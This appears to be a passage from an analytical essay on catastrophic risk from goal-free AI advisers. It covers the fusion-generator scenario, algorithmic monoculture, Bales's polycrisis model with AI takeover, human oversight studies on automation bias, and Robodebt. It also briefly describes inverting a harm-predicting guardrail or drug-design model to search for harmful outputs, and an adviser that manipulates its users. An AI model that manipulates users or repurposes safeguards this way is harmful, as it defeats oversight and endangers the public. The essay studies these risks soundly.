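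### The fusion generator

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, by John Wentworth, shows how a correct but incomplete answer could be dangerous. Wentworth imagines asking a language model to design a fusion generator he can build in his garage. The design works, but it can also be turned into a bomb. The model would have told him this if he had asked, but he didn't think to. Once enough people have the plans, someone works out how to make the bomb, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

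Wentworth's argument begins with the fact that nobody can take back published information. An AI limited to actions that can be undone, which some people hope would be safer, therefore couldn't share information and would be of little use.

He then argues that users can't be relied on to ask the right questions. People don't fully understand what they want, so they choose their questions badly, and they can't work out all the consequences of a large change, so they overlook dangers.

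Finally, people want powerful AI because it can reason about things that are too complicated for them, and those are the things whose dangers they are least likely to see. An adult can see how a table saw might hurt them, but Wentworth compares the user of a powerful AI to a two-year-old playing on top of one.

A commenter described how a model that imitates text could learn to leave out dangers. Suppose 100 people each invented a generator that could be made into a bomb, and 99 of them realised this and kept quiet, while the other missed it and published an article. Every article on how to build the generator would then come from somebody who had missed the danger, so a model asked to write one would leave it out too. The Scientist AI's Predictor should be less prone to this because it estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing articles. But a person or program would still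 have to ask it whether the generator could be made into a bomb.

Another commenter doubted the physics. Even with a design, the builder would have to obtain materials, and charging the equipment would use enough electricity to attract investigators. The scenario is therefore more useful as an example of how a good answer can cause harm than as a forecast about fusion.

### Whether people can learn in time

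Rohin Shah thought Wentworth's claim about users was too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and take more care with dangerous technologies. Programmers have tools that help them find errors, and large companies delegate work to specialists. Shah saw no reason why accident rates couldn't keep falling with AI until they approached zero. He agreed that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work themselves, but thought people could safely do some of it in the meantime.

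Wentworth compared dealing with a danger in a system's design to rolling dice once. If the roll goes well, everyone is safe from that danger. Leaving the danger to users means rolling every time somebody uses the system, and some of those rolls will go badly. He told a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until a small rubber wheel on one of the levers solved the problem.

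In Shah's version, people roll less and less often as they learn, so the total number of rolls stays limited. As a made-up example, if the risk of a disaster stays at 1% a year, there is a 63% chance of one within a century. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that the disaster ever happens is about 14%.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast the risk falls. Shah's historical evidence comes mostly from accidents that people survived and could investigate. It is less reassuring about a disaster that must be prevented the first time, or about a technology in which unfamiliar designs keep appearing, each with its own dangers.

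Mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, are a real case to compare with the fusion generator. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had considered the question thought that mirror life would hardly interact with us and would therefore be harmless, and some were working towards it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts how an international group of scientists warned at the end of 2024 that mirror life could threaten humanity's existence. Many of the researchers who had been working towards it signed the warning. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* reports that all known research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

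The case of mirror bacteria supports both sides. Experts overlooked the danger for some time, as Wentworth would expect, but they recognised it before anyone had built the bacteria, as Shah would hope. They had time to recognise it because mirror bacteria were probably decades away. If an oracle could tell a laboratory how to make them within a month, experts would have much less time.

One commenter objected instead that Wentworth's story is about dangerous technology rather than misaligned AI, and pointed out that the world could still end this way after somebody had solved the alignment problem. A human engineer could also have published the same plans with the same result. But this means that removing a system's goals would not be enough to make it safe.

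The commenter recommended keeping the most capable models private and tightly controlling what released models can do. A reply to a similar suggestion argued that restricting access is necessary but not enough, because a small group of well-meaning people could still ask for a generator design and forget to ask whether it could be used to make bombs.

### What a guardrail would catch

Wentworth thinks an AI system could become extremely safe if it could evaluate the safety of its own outputs, much as some table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to do this by forecasting the harm from releasing each answer. Users would not have to remember to ask whether an answer could help someone build a bomb, because the guardrail would check every answer for harm.

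It might work well for the fusion generator, because the model in that story already knows about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 1% if the system withholds the design. If it releases the design, the chance is 20% if the generator can be turned into a bomb and still 1% if it can't. The forecast then depends on how likely the Predictor thinks it is that the generator can be turned into a bomb:

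| Predictor's probability that the generator can become a bomb | Forecast risk if released | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 3.21 |
| 5% | 1.95% | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 1.02% | 0.02 |

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the design in the first two cases, so even a 5% suspicion would be enough. Bengio and colleagues rely on this effect when they argue that an honest Predictor will be cautious about hazards it is unsure of. But the design gets through in the last case. If the Predictor's data contain almost no sign of a danger, its forecast will omit the danger for the same reason its answer would. The guardrail is much better at catching dangers that users have overlooked than dangers that the system has missed, and the designers' safety bound doesn't cover the system's honest mistakes.

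People also have to tell the guardrail which harm to look for. If they specify only nuclear explosions, it will let through a generator whose waste poisons rivers. A broader description, such as the deaths of at least a million people, would cover both but would probably be harder to forecast. The designers want people to describe the harm in ordinary language and want the Predictor to allow for several interpretations.

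Badly chosen questions are harder to deal with. A good guardrail might predict that the ministry will plant the highest-yielding wheat everywhere and that a famine could follow. It would then withhold the answer, but the ministry would see only "noprediction" and wouldn't learn that it should have asked about the worst year. Withholding an answer can also do harm, as the 37% figure for doing nothing shows.

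One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that the system should keep talking to users until it was clear that they understood what their request would lead to. The commenter also considered an agent that learns its user's values. It could work out that the user wouldn't want a generator that put the world at risk, but it might also learn those values wrongly or manipulate the user. Preventing omissions this way would bring back the danger that non-agentic designs are supposed to remove.

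### The same mistake in many places

A country could probably survive even a bad mistake about wheat if it could buy grain from its neighbours. The mistake would be far more serious if the neighbours had made it too.

Suppose fifty countries each ask which grain variety to plant, and each answer has a 1% chance of recommending one that will fail. The average loss is half of one country's harvest, whether or not they share an adviser. But the chance that all fifty harvests fail is one in 10¹⁰⁰ with independent advisers, and 1% if one system gives every country the same answer. If all the harvests failed, nobody would have grain to sell.

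Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan. In 2021 they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judges who make more errors.

Using models from different companies might help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

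Shared errors also make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it marked their wrong answers as right if it would have given the same answers, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement in rejecting them may not all have been error.

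*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture, or excess agreement between models, can virtually disappear depending on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. For example, a question with one especially tempting wrong answer may mislead many models that have no defect in common. Whether the models share a defect matters when deciding what to blame, but it matters less to the fifty ministries, whose harvests would fail together in either case. It is less clear how far the multiple-choice results apply to the ministries, because each would be asking about different soils and climates.

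### A wrong answer in a crisis

People who act on a wrong answer can usually change course when they see the damage, but in a crisis they may not have time. Suppose a government's radar shows incoming missiles, and its leaders ask an oracle whether the signal is genuine. If it wrongly answers yes, they might order a nuclear strike within minutes. The error would be no worse than many others the oracle makes, but nobody could undo the strike.

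Critch and Tsimerman imagine a war that escalates through automated rules. Governments program "red lines" into enormous fleets of drones, which attack as soon as an opponent crosses one. Each attack crosses another of the opponent's red lines. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult in practice and fear looking weak, and the war eventually kills almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional killing because the states meant their drones to kill some people.

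A machine doesn't need goals to follow a fixed red line, but the drones act without anyone's approval, so they aren't tools in Karnofsky's sense. If the machines only gave advice, people would have to order every attack, and each order would be a chance to stop. How much protection this gives depends on whether people would question the advice under pressure. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to guard against, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a war is.

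### Slow accumulation

A catastrophe might also develop from many smaller harms. Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides this idea into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will cause or amount to a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agents have insatiable goals. He does include more limited agents, such as an AI chief executive.

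The first claim has the most support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and concentrated wealth, and none of these requires a machine with goals of its own. He also explains that accidents could get worse even if AI made fewer mistakes than people, because the failure of one component may bring down a whole complex, interconnected system.

For the second claim, Bales argues that some harms would leave society less able to deal with the others. At its peak, Covid left Britain's health service with little spare capacity, and a series of AI disasters could have a similar effect. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is, and rich people might do little about it because they are well protected. The argument is reasonable and has some historical support, but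 Bales doesn't estimate how strong the effects would be. He also deliberately concentrates on cases where things go wrong, though he recognises that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation, which would reduce other harms.

Bales himself calls any argument for the third claim speculative. He describes three ways the crisis could end:

- **Extreme concentration of power:** a few people, companies or countries gain lasting control.
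- **Systemic loss of control:** people hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody directs the result.
- **Takeover:** AI systems that seek power seize control of a weakened society.

An AI takeover requires agents, so a world with only goal-free systems would avoid one. People wouldn't directly hand over decisions to a system that only gives advice, but they could lose control in much the same way by always following its advice. Power could become concentrated even if the machines had no agency, but that would probably take people who wanted the power, which makes this outcome closer to misuse than to error. Bales's model gives good reasons to expect faulty answers to make other problems worse, but much weaker reasons to expect them to destroy humanity's future.

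Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended extinction, in which solar panels replace farmland, also becomes more speculative as it goes on. Early on, AI systems advise politicians who nearly promise to approve whatever the systems recommend, and the economy improves. A goal-free oracle could give that advice, but it could not fill the role of the robots that later take over the economy.

In the story, the food shortage becomes mass starvation only because of this robot economy. If landowners were only following an oracle's advice, scarcity would raise the price of food and make farming profitable again. Many people might die before farmers could restore the land, but the shortage would tend to correct itself. In the story it doesn't, because the hungry people have almost no money to spend. Goal-free advisers could lead to the same result only if a few people owned nearly everything and let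 the rest starve. Critch and Tsimerman describe how the robot economy might arise, but they don't show that it is likely.

### Whether a mistake could cause extinction

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation and two colleagues studied how AI could kill every human, and Vermeer summarises their results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, although a combination of engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone. They also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable.

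Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability to hide what it was doing, keep going after society collapsed, and persuade people to help it. A system without goals lacks the first by definition.

The greenhouse gas example shows why an objective matters. Suppose a tool recommended one of these gases as a cheap refrigerant without mentioning its effect on the climate. Factories would have to produce an enormous amount before it threatened everyone, and scientists would probably detect it in the atmosphere long before then. In Vermeer's scenario, the AI has to evade international monitoring, but a manufacturer that had made an honest mistake would have no reason to hide the gas.

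Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could easily kill everyone, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. This may be a good objection to Vermeer's view of hostile agents, but it doesn't show that accidental extinction is any more likely.

A better reason to doubt Vermeer's claim about accidents is that the team started from three known threats, so its results can't rule out a danger nobody has noticed. Still, the results suggest that a faulty answer is much more likely to cause a catastrophe that some people survive than extinction. Vermeer calls even the nuclear war "cataclysmic".

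### When a person supplies the aim

People can misuse an answer even when nothing is wrong with it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a demonstration in which researchers reversed part of a drug-design model's scoring, so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The experiment shows how easily people can redirect such a model, but nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so it doesn't show how deadly the new ones would be.

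The model had no goal of curing or poisoning anyone, and it worked equally well for either purpose. Removing a system's goals does nothing to prevent this kind of harm, because the user supplies the goal. Nothing in a system without goals would make it refuse a poisoner, so people have to build refusals into the surrounding software or control who can use the system.

The fusion generator is a different case, even though it ends with somebody building a bomb. The bomb-maker intended to kill but may never have used the AI, and Wentworth only wanted electricity. For Wentworth and the system, the deaths are incidental harm. Background checks on users that might have stopped the bomb-maker from asking for a weapon wouldn't have stopped Wentworth from publishing the plans.

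Some cases are harder to classify. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who suspects that if everyone buys AI systems to plan their business strategy, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway because his business needs the help. Grace asks whether losing the future this way is misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly, misalignment, because the systems pursued it, or an accident by the legislators who left the choice to people like Bob.

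Under Ward and colleagues' test for intention, Bob doesn't intend to lose the future, because he would have bought the system even if the future were already lost. For him the loss is incidental harm, however selfish the choice. The systems in Grace's story have aims of their own and would not take over without them. But a landowner who leased a field for solar panels despite expecting a famine would, like Bob, cause incidental harm, even if the advice came from a goal-free oracle.

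A guardrail can stop some misuse if it stays in place, but it has the same weakness as the drug model. To block harmful answers, the Predictor has to estimate harm accurately. Someone who obtained a copy could reverse the rule, as the researchers reversed the toxicity score, and have the software search for the answers with the highest predicted harm. Improving the Predictor's harm estimates to strengthen the guardrail would also make this search more effective.

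## How well people check the advice of machines

A tool or an oracle changes nothing until somebody acts on its output, so a person always has the chance to reject a bad answer. Karnofsky's case for tool AI depends on people recognizing bad answers and rejecting them.

Research on how people handle machine advice began in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine did not flag. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is ignoring correct advice. Someone who rejected all machine advice would show no automation bias, so a study has to measure both mistakes to show whether people check well.

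### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

To measure how often doctors catch errors, researchers must know which answers are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this in the summer of 2025. It tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the real recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

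In a trial of advice from ChatGPT, doctors who got error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors who got flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

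An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed new AI product suggested a category every time. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

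| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The product didn't exist, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real one that was wrong 30% of the time. But such frequent errors should also have made the radiologists more suspicious, and when the product's advice was wrong, even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

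### Explanations, warnings and silence

A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors, using imaging models that the team had systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and still lowered it by about nine when they came with explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

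*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
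|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors. The last column gives this little support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Part of the gain may simply reflect better advice. On the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the reasoning made no significant difference, although this comparison also leaves out cases where it might have helped most. The ranked list is the real surprise. Doctors use such lists to keep other possibilities in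 mind, yet radiologists who received one repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice most of the time. (Some of them might have made the same mistake unaided.)

Warnings have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

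The ratings came from three other language models, so they may work less well in practice. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. But Kim and colleagues found that models often share the errors that arise naturally, and in those cases the light would be green even though the advice was wrong.

Experience helps too, as it did with the mammograms. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that people with more professional experience relied less on the AI. It cautioned that they may also underuse accurate advice. Time pressure increased the advice's influence. Leaders who have minutes to decide whether a missile warning is genuine would therefore find it hard to question an oracle.

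A machine can also withhold its prediction when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, reports that this reduces the harm from automation bias overall but leads clinicians to miss more conditions that are present. A user who took "noprediction" from the Scientist AI's guardrail as a sign of safety could make the same kind of mistake.

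### Good advice that people ignore

Some evidence suggests that people are too sceptical of machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the West Point military academy with 1,592 members of the public. Both groups could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

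Rejecting correct advice can lead to worse decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American doctors on up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

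The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that looked for it but didn't find it. All four gave experts a task from their own work. Many of the nine paid online workers to do something they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend, and the workers had good reason to hurry. When experts did realistic tasks and still showed the bias, it was much weaker. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

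*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors in real clinics had adopted a chatbot's assessments by comparing their notes with those of doctors who had no chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This is reassuring, but the notes would also have been similar if the doctors had ignored the assessments, and the comparison doesn't show how they would have treated a serious error.

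People who know their work and have time to do it probably check machines' advice better than the most alarming experiments suggest. But the planted errors still lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan, who had expertise and training in AI.

### Robodebt

No trial lasts long enough to show what happens when an institution relies on a machine for years, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented case. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry, which described the scheme as "a system of business rules" that could take only specific, defined actions. The scheme used simple automation, not a model that had learned from data, so it plainly had no goals.

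The inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The program compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. People were entitled to benefits based on what they actually earned each fortnight, but an employer's figure could cover a whole year. If a person didn't reply to the department's letter, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly across the fortnights it covered.

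Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and spent the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The program would spread her A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. It would then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to, and could add a 10% penalty.

By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The false debts were incidental harm by Ward and colleagues' test, because genuine debts would have met the government's savings target just as well.

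The scheme had removed most of the people who might have caught the error. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and asking employers for details before deciding whether there was a debt. From September 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. The promised savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, so the designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

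The remaining staff did notice problems with the debts. Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions at the welfare agency Centrelink, told the inquiry that the basis for the debts "seemed bizarre or magical". Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that employees who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. A front-line worker, Ms Taylor, wrote back that Campbell was being misled, according to The Canberra Times.

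Senior officials had also received warnings. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. When tribunal members later ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt, the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The government stopped averaging in November 2019, when it was about to settle a court case it could not win.

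Automation bias explains little of this. The Commission's overview describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and the people who worked most closely with the program were among the first to distrust it. With tool AI, too, catching an error doesn't help if the person who catches it has no power to stop the process. The Commission recommended that managers have a proper way to respond to feedback from front-line staff, and that agencies make automated rules available for independent experts to examine.

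### Voters who ask a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no professional training in the subject and no colleague to consult. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested what chatbots told voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Of the responses to general questions in English, 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. ISD judged that 12% could seriously mislead people and affect their ability to vote. For example, two responses from Muse Spark said the election was on 4 November, a day late. Another 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or the accepted forms of identification.

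A separate test reported by CyberScoop showed clearer progress. In Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, two models' error rates had fallen to zero. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of responses linked to the state's election website.

Omissions are harder to catch than errors. A voter who is told to vote on 4 November may notice that the date is a Wednesday, but can't tell from a list of four candidates that there is a fifth. Experiments on automation bias provide little evidence about how well people catch omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that it measured only whether people follow wrong advice, and the trials in Pakistan tested whether doctors would find planted errors.

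### How many errors get through

The number of errors that people act on follows from a short formula:

errors that get through = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a million voters each ask one question, and 12% of the answers, or 120,000, could mislead them. If half of the voters who receive these answers check them against an official source, the other 60,000 rely on them.

A more accurate system doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors people miss, because they may check it less. Suppose a medical system gives a million answers a day, 1% of them wrong, and doctors catch 90% of the errors. They miss 1,000 errors a day. If a new version makes a tenth as many errors, but the doctors stop checking after a few months of good results, they still miss 1,000 a day.

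These totals don't show how the errors are distributed, and checking doesn't remove the danger that the fifty ministries faced when they shared one adviser on grain. Suppose 1,000 hospitals ask for the right dose of a new drug, each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and each catches a wrong answer 90% of the time. If the hospitals use independent advisers, about ten get a wrong answer and about one acts on it. If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that no hospital gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all of them do and about 100 act on it. The average is again the same, but only the shared model creates a real chance, about 1%, that 50 or more hospitals give the wrong dose.

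The one advantage of the shared error is that any of the 900 hospitals could notice it and warn the others. This helps only if somebody collects the warnings and acts on them. Robodebt's error was the same everywhere and newspapers reported it widely within months, but it continued for almost three more years.

The calculation also assumes that each hospital checks independently. If the wrong dose looks plausible because every textbook has the same gap, the hospitals will tend to miss it together. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 hospitals catch the error or all miss it, and the chance that they all give the wrong dose is one in a thousand. If they all missed it, a doctor who phoned another hospital for a second opinion would be given the same wrong dose.

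### Advisers that know more than their users

In Goh and colleagues' trial, the model outscored the doctors who worked without it. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA asked whether AI might soon give better care alone than with a doctor's help, and its answer, according to Medical Economics, was "quite possibly". epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) raises the possibility that a doctor's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

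A human supervisor can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a system gets 990 of 1,000 cases right. Its supervisor corrects half of the ten errors but also replaces 5% of the correct answers with wrong ones, which adds about 50 errors. Supervision therefore raises the total from ten errors to about 55, so a hospital that counted errors would remove the supervisor.

If one error could be a catastrophe, errors should be weighed by the harm they do rather than counted. If the 50 mistaken corrections each prolong a patient's treatment by a week, and one of the system's ten errors would poison a city's water, a supervisor with an even chance of catching that error is worth keeping. This is the strongest reason to keep people in charge of a system that is usually better than they are, but it assumes that they can still recognise the disastrous answer.

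None of these experiments can show whether people would catch the errors of a system far more capable than they are. Researchers need to know the right answer before they can count mistakes, so every wrong diagnosis in these trials was one that some human expert could identify. A far more capable system would be most valuable on questions that no expert can answer, where researchers could not count its mistakes. Its errors might also be much rarer than three in six or 12 in 40, and these trials provide little evidence of how well people watch for an error that comes once in ten thousand answers. The advisers in these trials were also not trying to persuade anyone, as an oracle with an incentive to manipulate its readers might.

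The inexperienced radiologists are perhaps the closest available comparison to people whose adviser knows more than they do. They rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. But they were trained radiologists who could examine the images themselves, whereas a minister who asks an oracle about a new pathogen may have no evidence except the answer.
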